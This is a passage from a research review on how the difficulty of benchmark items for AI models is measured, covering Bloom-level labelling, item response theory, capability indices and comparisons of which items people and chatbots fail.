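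A classifier can also do well on one kind of text and fail on another. Huber and Niklaus trained one on about 21,000 learning objectives, like those a course might list, and it scored 0.92 out of 1 on new objectives. When they used it on benchmark tasks, its agreement with human and AI graders was never above 0.04, where 0 is chance. On the same tasks, large language models' agreement with the human labels averaged 0.63.

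GPT-4o's labels may also contain systematic errors. Li and colleagues told the model that difficulty and Bloom level are different things, and that it should classify questions by the thinking they require. But their instructions also listed typical verbs for each level, such as "solve" for "apply" and "compare" for "analyse". This could lead the model to judge a task by its verb, a mistake Webb warns against. If it does, its labels may mostly reflect how different benchmarks phrase their questions.

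Experts find some questions hard to classify too. *BloomEval* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof that a certain sum of fractions is at least 3/2. Of three labelling models, one classified it as "apply", one as "analyse" and one as "evaluate". An expert chose "analyse", reasoning that breaking down the expression mattered more than carrying out or checking the proof.

*BloomEval* contains 94,602 mathematics problems. When the three labelling models agreed on a problem's level, experts changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels they checked. They changed 7.2% when two of the three agreed, and 33.4% when all three had disagreed and a stronger model had relabelled the problem. Duan and colleagues report that agreement between the original three models and human experts averaged 0.81.

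Other models had much more trouble recovering these labels. Given only the problem, 14 models named the benchmark's level correctly 30% to 48% of the time on average. With worked solutions, this rose to 42% to 58%. Most of the 14 were newer than the labelling models, so they are unlikely to have struggled because they lacked general ability. Much of the original agreement may have come from the detailed labelling instructions and examples.

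These results measure how well models identify a problem's level, not whether they can solve it. DeepSeek-R1 correctly labeled 57% of "remember" problems and 38% of "create" problems, but a model could solve a problem and still label it "evaluate" when the benchmark's label is "create". Duan and colleagues do report that xAI's Grok-3 solved 55% of 400 higher-level problems with ordinary step-by-step prompting, but they give no matching figure for lower-level problems, so this result can't show whether accuracy falls at higher levels.

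They also labelled each step of the models' solutions and looked for skipped levels. If models had to go through the taxonomy's levels in order, skipping one should be more common in wrong answers. For 12 of the 14 models, it was slightly more common in correct ones. Wrong answers were much more likely never to reach the problem's assigned level. For Grok-3, 34% of wrong answers never reached it, compared with 9% of correct ones. But some of those solutions may be unfinished, and this measure can't predict a failure before the model has tried the problem.

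Duan and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 20,000 new problems to get enough at the lowest and highest levels. Differences in accuracy between levels could therefore come from differences in how people and AI write problems. The quality of the problems is also a concern. One "create" example in the paper asks for a proof that any polygon with six or more sides can be split into exactly three pentagons. This is impossible for an ordinary polygon with 16 sides, because three pentagons have only 15 sides in total, so a model shouldn't be marked wrong for failing to prove it.

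### Gaps at the top of the scale

Researchers disagree about which levels are most common in existing benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues labelled 23 benchmarks and found that most questions were at "remember" or "understand", both overall and in the mathematics group. Li and colleagues found that "apply" and "analyse" were the most common levels in all four of their subjects. The two studies used different collections of benchmarks, but both included GSM8K and other mathematics benchmarks, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the graders.

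There is more agreement that the top of the scale is rarely tested. None of the 43 tasks that Huber and Niklaus examined reached "evaluate" or "create", and Zhang and colleagues also found very little that tested creation. Chen and colleagues left out both levels because they doubted that multiple-choice questions could test them properly.

Accuracy is hard to measure on open-ended tasks. Huber and Niklaus suggest testing "create" by asking models for advice and having people compare it with human advice. That can show which advice people prefer, but there is no fixed standard for a correct answer. Very little accuracy data therefore supports any claim that AI fails at creative work because it is at the top of Bloom's taxonomy.

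### Reading the level from inside a model

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) examines whether a question's Bloom level can be predicted from a language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes the question. It uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from a weighted sum of the activations. In three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the probes identify the Bloom level with about 95% accuracy.

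The model's activations contain enough information to tell the taxonomy levels apart, but this doesn't mean that the model uses that information or that it is more likely to fail at higher levels. The activations also carry information about the words in a question, and words such as "define" and "design" often indicate the level.

A classifier may not need a language model's activations. *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy* (2025) reports 94% accuracy on a small set of questions using a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method, on the text alone. High accuracy at naming levels can therefore come from fairly simple features of the text, though the two figures come from different questions and don't show which method is better.

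Researchers could first train a probe to identify a question's taxonomy level from the model's activations, using questions with one set of verbs, and test it on questions with another. They could then check whether the probe's output predicts the model's errors among questions of the same format, subject and length. To test for a causal effect, they would have to alter the part of the activations that represents the level, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the model makes more mistakes.

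## How does item response theory measure difficulty for AI systems?

An accuracy of 60% at some taxonomy level could mean the items are hard or the models are weak. Item response theory (IRT) can separate the two because it estimates item difficulty and model ability together. It was developed for exams, to compare students who sit different papers. Researchers can use its difficulty estimate for each item to test whether items at higher taxonomy levels are harder for AI.

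### From a table of answers to a difficulty scale

Suppose four models answer three items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Item 3 looks hardest, and models A and B look strongest. Turning this into numbers requires a rule that links ability and difficulty to the chance of success. The simplest is the one-parameter formula, also known as the Rasch formula:

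P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and e is about 2.718. The chance of success depends only on the gap between θ and b, and is 50% when they are equal. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most likely. With the Rasch formula, these are the values at which the expected number of right answers for each model and each item equals the actual number. For this table, the abilities are about 0.87 for A and B and −0.87 for C and D, and the difficulties are −1.29, 0 and 1.29. Model A's chances of answering the three items correctly are then 90%, 71% and 40%, which add up to its actual total of 2. The same steps work for millions of answers, though twelve are far too few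 for a reliable estimate.

The zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would leave the gaps, and so the predictions, unchanged.

If models A and B answer the same items and get the same number right, the Rasch formula gives them the same ability, even if only B solved the hardest item. When models answer different items, difficulty matters, so getting two of three hard items right gives a higher ability than getting two of three easy ones right. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) explains that difficulties stay comparable even if nobody answered every item. The sets of items that different respondents answer still have to overlap somewhat, so that all the items are linked.

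The two-parameter formula adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Discrimination (a) is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. With a = 1, the model in the example above still has chances of 73% and 27%. The chances become 88% and 12% with a = 2, and 62% and 38% with a = 0.5. An item with very low discrimination barely separates strong models from weak ones.

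A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of answering correctly by guessing. If that minimum is 25% on a four-option question, the 27% chance rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%.

These formulas make assumptions that benchmarks often violate. One is that a single ability is enough to describe each model. Another is local independence, which means that once a model's ability is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), local independence often fails when items paraphrase each other, share a passage or can be solved with the same narrow trick. Ten rewordings of one question then count as ten independent pieces of evidence, which makes the ability estimate look more certain than it is.

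### Shorter tests and capability indices

In 2016, John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu applied IRT to language-processing systems, estimating difficulty from people's answers. In 2019, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used machine-learning classifiers as the test-takers and estimated difficulty from the classifiers' errors. Most later work on AI also estimates difficulty from AI results, often to make testing cheaper.

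An item reveals little about a model that is almost certain to pass or fail it. Under the two-parameter formula, the information an item gives about ability is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of success. With a = 1, an item is worth 0.25 at a 50% chance and only about 0.05 at a 95% chance. A test can therefore be much shorter if it keeps choosing items near the model's estimated ability.

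In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied IRT to models still in training. They estimated item difficulties and discriminations from the results of 102 other models, then tested saved versions of six models on six benchmarks. To test the method, they used each model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests similar abilities. With ten random items and ordinary accuracy, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Using IRT ability instead of accuracy cut this error to 14.1, and also choosing the items adaptively cut it to 10.1. With 500 items the gain was small, from 9.1 to 8.3.

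Adaptive selection also made scores steadier from one saved version of a model to the next. Earlier methods used IRT to pick one short test for all models, and critics objected that this made scores less stable. Hofmann and colleagues confirm this, finding that one such 100-item test gave noisier training curves than 100 random items. They attribute the extra noise to giving every model the same items.

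*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of IRT with several abilities per model to answers from 65 models to 109,564 items. Given a new model's answers to just 16 items, the method could predict its scores on 112 other tasks it hadn't attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The item difficulties came from other models' answers to those tasks, so the result doesn't show that IRT can predict failures on new kinds of tasks.

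The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Each model gets one capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

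Researchers can use the index to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, including models released years apart. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a limited time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, gives the example of the first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

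Like an average score, the index can't show which items a model will fail. It also misses specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI.

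### What the estimates depend on

The Rasch formula assumes that the gap in difficulty between two items is the same for every model. If that were true, it wouldn't matter which models were in the pool, but real models have different strengths. Suppose an older model solves 20% of arithmetic items and 50% of analysis items, while a newer one solves 95% and 80%. Arithmetic items must be 1.4 units harder than analysis items to fit the older model, but about 1.6 units easier to fit the newer one. No single pair of difficulties fits both, so the estimates depend on how many models of each kind are in the pool.

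Huber and Niklaus found a similar change with "apply" tasks. Most of the weaker models did worse on these than on "analyse" tasks, while GPT-4 did better. A difficulty scale built from old models could therefore put a taxonomy's levels in a different order from a scale built from today's models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) warn in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that all IRT estimates may change when the test-takers or items do, and they propose ability estimates that need only one model.

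A large pool can also contain much less evidence than its size suggests. Krumdick and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results, covers thousands of models but that most are adaptations of a few base models. Related models tend to fail the same items. The usual correction for grouped samples is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of models, m is the size of each family and r is the correlation between family members' results on an item. With 1,000 models in families of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 39.

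Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out near-duplicate models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models whose answer patterns all had pairwise correlations below 0.8. A correlation just below 0.8 is still high, so even these models aren't fully independent.

Standard IRT also can't estimate the difficulty of an item nobody has attempted. When every model fails an item, the answers show that it is hard but not how hard, so Hofmann and colleagues effectively give all such items the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than the whole pool will soon solve some of these items, and the old estimates can't predict which ones. New benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them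 yet.

Difficulty can also be predicted from an item's text. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models. They then trained a small network to predict which of two questions is harder, using numerical summaries of their wording. The network can rank questions that no model has tried, but it doesn't show in human terms what makes one harder than another.

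### Testing whether taxonomy levels explain difficulty

The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer described in 1973, makes an item's difficulty depend on what the item demands. In place of a separate difficulty for each item, it uses a weighted sum:

b = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Each q is 1 if the item has a certain demand and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the difficulty that demand adds, and c is a constant. Suppose c is −1, carrying out a procedure adds 0.5, and combining sources adds 1.5. An item with both demands has a difficulty of 1, so a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. An item that needs only the procedure has a difficulty of −0.5, and the same model has an 82% chance.

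To test Bloom's taxonomy, researchers would give each level above "remember" its own code, q. The weight for "analyse" would then measure how much harder an "analyse" item is than a "remember" item. If higher levels are harder, the weights should rise from level to level. Researchers could also add codes for answer format, length and subject. If the weights for the levels then shrank to almost nothing, the levels had predicted difficulty only because they were correlated with those features.

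This method can also predict the difficulty of an item nobody has answered from its codes alone. The original version assumes that items with the same codes are equally difficult, so if Bloom levels were the only codes, every "analyse" item would be equally hard. Later versions allow each item to differ from its predicted difficulty, and the size of those differences shows how much the taxonomy leaves unexplained. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces this line of work from Fischer to a general framework published by Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson in 2004.

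Nobody appears to have published a linear logistic test model of AI results that uses Bloom, Webb or SOLO levels as its codes. Ye, Zhou and colleagues came close in *K-12EduBench*. They had experts assign Bloom levels to school exam questions in nine subjects, and fitted the three-parameter formula to the answers of 23 models. But their main analysis tests whether models can name a question's Bloom level, and doesn't relate the levels to difficulty.

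Their data could support a rough first test. With 23 independent test-takers, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is at least 0.42, so the 95% interval for any one item would be at least 1.6 units wide. Averaging over hundreds of items per level would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't remove errors caused by the choice of models.

In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) did something similar with features that a language model proposed. They estimated Rasch difficulties from the answers of up to 5,000 models, then showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of easy and hard questions and asked it what made the difference. Another model checked which questions had each proposed feature. The features they selected explained 37% of the variation in difficulty among new school mathematics problems and 58% among new logic puzzles. They explained only 9% on WinoGrande,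 a test of common-sense reasoning.

The mathematics problems in which later calculations depend on intermediate results were about 1.5 units harder than the others, enough to cut a model's chance of success from 73% to 38%. Webb would count many of these calculations as simple, so his Depth of Knowledge levels will miss an important source of AI failure if this pattern holds elsewhere. However, the features came from patterns in AI results, so their success at predicting difficulty is not evidence that a taxonomy written for people would do as well.

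### Why a difficulty estimate doesn't explain failure

In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable if they score well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models score poorly on them. This circularity doesn't harm the estimates, because a computer can solve for capability and difficulty at once, as in the table of four models. But a difficulty calculated from models' failures can't explain those failures, so saying that models fail an item because its difficulty is 3 adds nothing.

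An item's difficulty estimate can still help predict whether another model will fail the same item. But the cause of the difficulty could be long calculations, missing knowledge or a mistake in the answer key. In an example from Land and Bikel, the key marks a model wrong if it rejects the supposedly better answer, which says that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

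To find mislabelled items, Land and Bikel fitted each item's results twice, once assuming that a sufficiently able model would always match the answer key and once assuming that it never would. If the second assumption fits better, stronger models match the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, judging by reference labels produced with the help of AI. The ordinary one-parameter formula would give many of these items very high difficulty scores.

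A better explanation of why models fail needs evidence beyond those failures. Cui and colleagues tested proposed sources of difficulty by editing questions to add or remove them, for example by adding a fourth kind of clothing to a shopping problem. Edits meant to make mathematics problems harder cut average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make other problems easier raised it from 26% to 58%. The predictions came before the new answers, so the results could have contradicted them. The edits may also have changed the questions in other ways. The models tested all had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the same edits may affect the strongest models less.

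## Do people and AI models fail the same items?

Taxonomy levels only weakly predict which items people will fail, and exam results are a more direct guide. Once hundreds of students have answered a set of items, researchers know how hard each one is for people and can check whether AI models fail the same ones.

People and AI models fail the same items to some extent. In most comparisons, items that are harder for people are also harder for models. But the link is usually too weak to predict which items a model will fail, and it is almost absent on one chemistry test.

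### Twenty-one models and four exams

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They gave 21 language models, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, four sets of exam questions that real test-takers had already answered.

The medical set has 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each tried by more than 300 medical students. Another 793 questions come from Cambridge exams and test understanding of English passages. The rest, 1,338 on reading and writing and 1,385 on maths, come from the SAT, an American college admission test. The medical and Cambridge questions have numerical difficulties, while the SAT questions are only marked easy, medium or hard.

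The researchers fitted the Rasch formula to the models' answers to get a model difficulty for each item, then compared it with human difficulty using the Spearman correlation. They also measured two kinds of mismatch. The savant rate is the share of items in the hardest third for people that over 90% of the models (at least 19 of the 21) solve. The brittleness rate is the share of items in the easiest third for people that fewer than half of the models solve.

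| Exam | Correlation | All items that over 90% of models solve | Savant rate | Brittleness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Models as a group solve many items that people find hard, but they rarely fail items that people find easy. The Cambridge brittleness rate of 0.4% amounts to about one question.

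The savant rate is informative only when compared with the rate for all items. If human difficulty had no bearing on models, the two rates would be equal. They are close on the medical questions, at 70% for the hard items and 76% for all items. On SAT maths, nearly all models solve 32% of the hard items but 55% of all items, so human difficulty does help predict which items models fail there. Medical questions are often hard for students because they depend on rarely used facts, and a model may have seen those facts many times in its training text, which could explain the difference.

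These correlations are close to early results for ChatGPT. Studies of its answers to medical exam questions found correlations of around −0.3 between a question's difficulty for people and ChatGPT's success on it, which is equivalent to around 0.3 with failure.

### How a ceiling lowers the correlation

A low correlation can also mean that the test is too easy for the models. Suppose ten items run from easiest to hardest for people. A group of models always solves the first seven, and its failure rates on the last three rise in the human order. No item is harder than another for people but easier for the models. The Spearman correlation is still only 0.81, because the first seven items all have a failure rate of zero and so share one rank for the models.

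The ceiling matters more as more items reach it. If a share t of the items is tied at the top and all the others follow the human order exactly, the correlation is about

√(1 − t³)

When the share of tied items, t, is 75.6%, as on the medical exam, the correlation is 0.75. Real results are messier, because one error by a weak model is enough to make an item look slightly harder than similar items. If the order among the easy items is entirely random, the correlation drops to 1 − t³, or about 0.57.

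The medical correlation is 0.13, well below either figure, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation. The savant rate supports the same conclusion. But because of the ceiling, most of the evidence about what is hard for models comes from about a quarter of the questions.

Adding weaker models produces more failures, but not always useful ones. Llama 2 7B scored 23% on SAT maths, about what random guessing gives on four options. Strong models produce too few failures. GPT-5 scored between 92% and 98% on the four exams, and its 5% failure rate on the medical questions comes to only 36 items.

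### Judging difficulty is a separate task

Li and colleagues also showed the models each item with its correct answer and asked them to rate how difficult it was. These ratings measure how well a model can estimate what students find difficult, not whether the model has difficulty with the same items.

The ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. The researchers conclude that models' actual results match human difficulty even less well than their ratings do. This is true of the best raters and of combined ratings, which reached 0.66 on SAT maths, but not of the averages. For the four exams in the table's order, the average model's ratings had correlations of 0.13, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41, almost the same as those for actual results.

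A model's difficulty ratings also predicted its own errors poorly. The average AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing, and GPT-5's was 0.67. The paper calls this "metacognitive blindness", but the models were estimating difficulty in the role of a test developer, after seeing the answer, and were never asked how likely they were to fail. The low average may partly reflect differences between what students and models find hard.

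Telling a model to answer as a weak student didn't close that gap. Its accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

Questions can also be difficult for the people who mark them. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers. A question counted as difficult if human markers disagreed about the scores, and this difficulty had no detectable effect on how well models agreed with the markers. However, most pupils may fail a question that is easy to mark, so the result doesn't directly show whether models and pupils fail the same items. The data also cover only ten questions and are consistent with a wide range of effects in both directions.

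### Two correlations from one set of maths ratings

The *RIDE* project described earlier compared its 35 models' results with difficulty ratings on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition maths. Human-rated difficulty had a correlation of 0.34 with IRT difficulty but −0.52 with average accuracy, two figures that seem to conflict.

The signs differ because 0.34 relates the ratings to model difficulty, while −0.52 relates them to model accuracy. The sizes differ because the team calculated 0.34 from individual questions, but calculated −0.52 after averaging the models' accuracy over all the questions at each rating level.

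The published figures are consistent with exactly ten levels. The team also reports a Kendall correlation of −0.511. The size of this correlation is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten levels make 45 pairs, and 34 in the expected order with 11 reversed gives (34 − 11)/45, or 0.511.

As with taxonomy levels, averaging usually makes a trend look stronger than it is for single items. Even so, a figure of −0.52 means that models did better on several higher levels than on lower ones. Each level counts equally, though some may contain too few questions for a reliable average.

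With only ten levels, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. The item-level figure is based on 2,000 questions and is accurate to within about 0.04. It is the more useful of the two for predicting failures on single items, but it is modest.

Using IRT makes almost no difference here. The models' plain error rate on each question correlated at 0.336 with the ratings, and IRT difficulty correlated at 0.342. When every model answers every question, the Rasch formula ranks questions in the same order as their error rates. The gap seems to come from 400 artificial test-takers that the team added to steady the estimates.

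Another weakness is that the ratings are judgements about the questions rather than counts of how many people failed them. Language models may even have made these judgements, since Li and colleagues mention that researchers now use such models to apply the Art of Problem Solving scale automatically.

A second *RIDE* experiment suggests more directly that models can fail for reasons that shouldn't trouble people. It collected rewritten questions in which only the presentation had changed. One original question describes a table tennis tournament with twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones. The rewritten version calls the two numbers R and L and states that R = 2L. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B solved the original but failed the rewritten version.

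Across such pairs, average accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on questions that models had found easy, and from 63% to 44% on hard ones. The team assumes that people would find both versions equally difficult, which is plausible for the tennis question, but nobody tested the pairs on people. The model that rewrote the questions had been trained to make them harder for other models, so ordinary rewording would probably lower accuracy less.

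### Word puzzles and a linguistics olympiad

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) gives a clearer picture of newer models, using a benchmark of word puzzles built from Dutch Wikipedia. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". Three Dutch speakers tried each of the 200 test puzzles and got 54% right on average.

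The table shows each model's accuracy, in per cent, on puzzles grouped by how many of the three people solved them. Gemma 3 27B was the best open-weight model tested, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the best OpenAI model tested.

| Model | No one (43 puzzles) | One person (47) | Two people (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
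| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum reasoning) | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

Accuracy rises steadily with the number of people who solved a puzzle, except in the weakest model. Based on these figures, ranking the puzzles by that number would predict GPT-4.1's successes with an AUROC of about 0.70 and GPT-5.6 Sol's with about 0.71. Only three people tried each puzzle, so the number who solved it is a rough measure of human difficulty, and a larger group would probably predict better.

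Human difficulty predicts a model's relative success better than its absolute success. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly six times as often on puzzles that no person solved as on those that everyone solved, but it still solved 72.5% of the puzzles that no person solved. Van Noord and Voors examined these by hand and couldn't find a single reason for the model's advantage.

Some features had similar effects on people and models. Both did better when the answer was a common word in Dutch newspapers, with correlations of 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Answers with many entries on Wikipedia were also easier for both. Clue length had almost no effect on people and at most a small effect on models.

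The puzzles have the same format and call for the same kind of thinking, so a teacher using Bloom's taxonomy would probably put most of them at the same level. That level couldn't separate easy puzzles from hard ones, whereas human results did for both groups.

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before the problems were released, so no model could have seen them in training. Contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a small set of examples, then apply and explain them. Members of the olympiad's jury marked selected AI answers with the criteria they used for the students.

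For each criterion, Sánchez and colleagues compared the share of students who met it with the share of AI systems that did. The Spearman correlation was 0.57, higher than in any of the four exams. They suggest that some of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

This is encouraging for human difficulty as a predictor, but the comparison has little data on AI systems. The jury marked only five, so the share of systems that met a criterion can take just six values. Two of the five met very few criteria, scoring 5.9 and 2.5 points against 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the variation therefore comes from the other three, one of which was a combination of four models, with the organisers using the answer key to pick the best answer for each task. People and AI systems also differed in which whole problems they found harder. The problem on Iquito, a language of Peru, was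 relatively easier for people, and the one on Komnzo, from Papua New Guinea, was relatively easier for the AI systems.

### Is any range of easy items free of errors?

People deciding which tasks to give a model may care more about whether it is reliable on easy tasks than about the overall correlation. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), using GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models and tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions. The models failed more often on items that are harder for people, but even the larger and more heavily trained models had no error-free range of easy items.

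The near-zero brittleness rates in the four exams are consistent with this, because an easy item counts as brittle only if most models fail it. If each of 21 models failed 10% of the easy items, but mostly different ones, the brittleness rate would be zero.

Newer models fail much less often on easy items, but they still fail some. On the puzzles that all three people solved, GPT-4.1 was wrong 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong 5% of the time. Part of that 5% could come from disputed answers, since the researchers found several valid alternatives only after checking the models' mistakes.

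### Comparing people and chatbots with equal scores

A correlation across a whole test doesn't show which items people and models differ on. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can identify them. Test developers normally use it to find unfair questions, such as a maths problem whose complicated wording makes it harder for pupils still learning the language than for others who are equally good at maths.

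Suppose researchers want to know whether the last item on a 22-item test favours students or chatbots. They compare students and chatbots with the same number of correct answers on the other 21 items, say 15. If 60% of these students and 90% of these chatbot runs pass the last item, the students' odds of passing are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the chatbots' odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds ratio is 9/1.5 = 6, so the item strongly favours chatbots. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and by a common convention anything above 2 is large.

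The researchers repeat this for every score and combine the results. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines them into a single odds ratio. Logistic regression instead fits a formula to everyone at once:

log odds of passing = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

R is the score on the other items, and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If β₃ is zero, chatbots have the same advantage or disadvantage, β₂, at every score. In the example, β₂ would be the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. If β₃ isn't zero, the advantage changes with the score and may reverse.

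Differential item functioning (DIF) measures only relative strengths. When two groups have the same total score, an advantage on some items has to come with a disadvantage on others. A model that beats people on every item can still show DIF against it on the items where its lead is smallest.

### What chemistry teachers' traps do to chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied these methods to a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 Israeli high-school students and to a 40-item maths section of a university entrance exam. They ran six chatbots (an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) 20 times each on both tests.

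Logistic regression flagged ten items on each test. Two chemistry experts then reviewed the chemistry items and tried to explain the differences. The table lists the eight items they discussed, with the percentages of students and of chatbot runs that passed each.

| Item | Content | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | what happens when table salt dissolves | 56.3 | 86.5 |
| 16 | concentration through a series of changes to a solution | 42.9 | 91.7 |
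| 17 | conservation of matter in a reaction | 48.4 | 97.9 |
| 19 | oxidation states and electron transfer | 37.4 | 80.2 |
| 6 | diagrams of particles in solutions | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| 7 | diagrams of particles in solutions | 96.8 | 66.7 |
| 14 | from the volume of a gas to a mass, in several steps | 82.7 | 45.8 |
| 15 | reacting gases, with a key condition left implicit | 78.3 | 36.5 |

These are large reversals. Across all 22 items, the Spearman correlation between students' and chatbots' pass rates is only about 0.05. With so few items, the true figure could easily be 0.4 higher or lower. Still, on this test, knowing which items students failed would barely have helped predict which ones these chatbots failed.

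The experts noticed that chatbots avoided mistakes that students make. Many students think that salt consists of atoms, and item 12 has wrong options designed to attract them. Item 17 is easy to get wrong if you consider only the metal and not the rest of the system. In the experts' view, chatbots do well when a task follows formal rules and intuition misleads.

They found that chatbots had difficulty interpreting images, noticing what the wording implies, and carrying out long calculations. In item 15, for example, the phrase "the volumes were measured under the same conditions" hints that gas volumes are proportional to amounts. The diagrams in items 6 and 7 leave out the water molecules or link labels to particles, which are conventions students have learned in class.

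The explanation based on long calculations is the least convincing. Item 16 also has several stages, each depending on the last, yet 92% of the chatbot runs passed it. Something other than the number of steps must explain the difference between items 14 and 16.

The experts' explanations also call for caution because the experts knew which group each item favoured before they looked for reasons, and they didn't review the unflagged items. Some of those may also contain diagrams or subtle wording without causing chatbots trouble. Nobody tested the explanations by changing the items, for instance by replacing a diagram with a description. The paper also doesn't explain why only 24% of chatbot runs passed item 22, compared with 66% of students.

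The experts didn't use a taxonomy, and their features don't correspond to the levels of one. By the revised Bloom definitions, working out oxidation states and converting a gas volume to a mass both count as "apply", because both involve carrying out a known procedure, yet chatbots had an advantage on the first and a disadvantage on the second. Interpreting a diagram and explaining why matter is conserved both count as "understand", but chatbots did badly on the first and well on the second. None of the three taxonomies has a level for reading images, a skill that seems to have mattered most for items 6 and 7.

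For every item that both statistical methods flagged, on both tests, the Mantel–Haenszel and regression tables give opposite directions. Reversed labels are a more likely explanation than a disagreement between the methods, which is how Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the mismatch. On the chemistry test, only the regression's directions match the pass rates.

### Twenty runs are not twenty students

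DIF methods assume that each test-taker is a separate draw from a population. Students differ in what they have learned, but twenty runs of one chatbot use the same trained model and differ only because it picks its words partly at random. If one run scores higher than another, the difference is due to chance rather than ability.

The correction for related models described earlier also applies here. If runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.5, 120 runs (20 per chatbot) are equivalent to about 11 independent test-takers. At a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 7. Statistical tests that treat the runs as 120 separate test-takers will therefore make the results look far more certain than they are.

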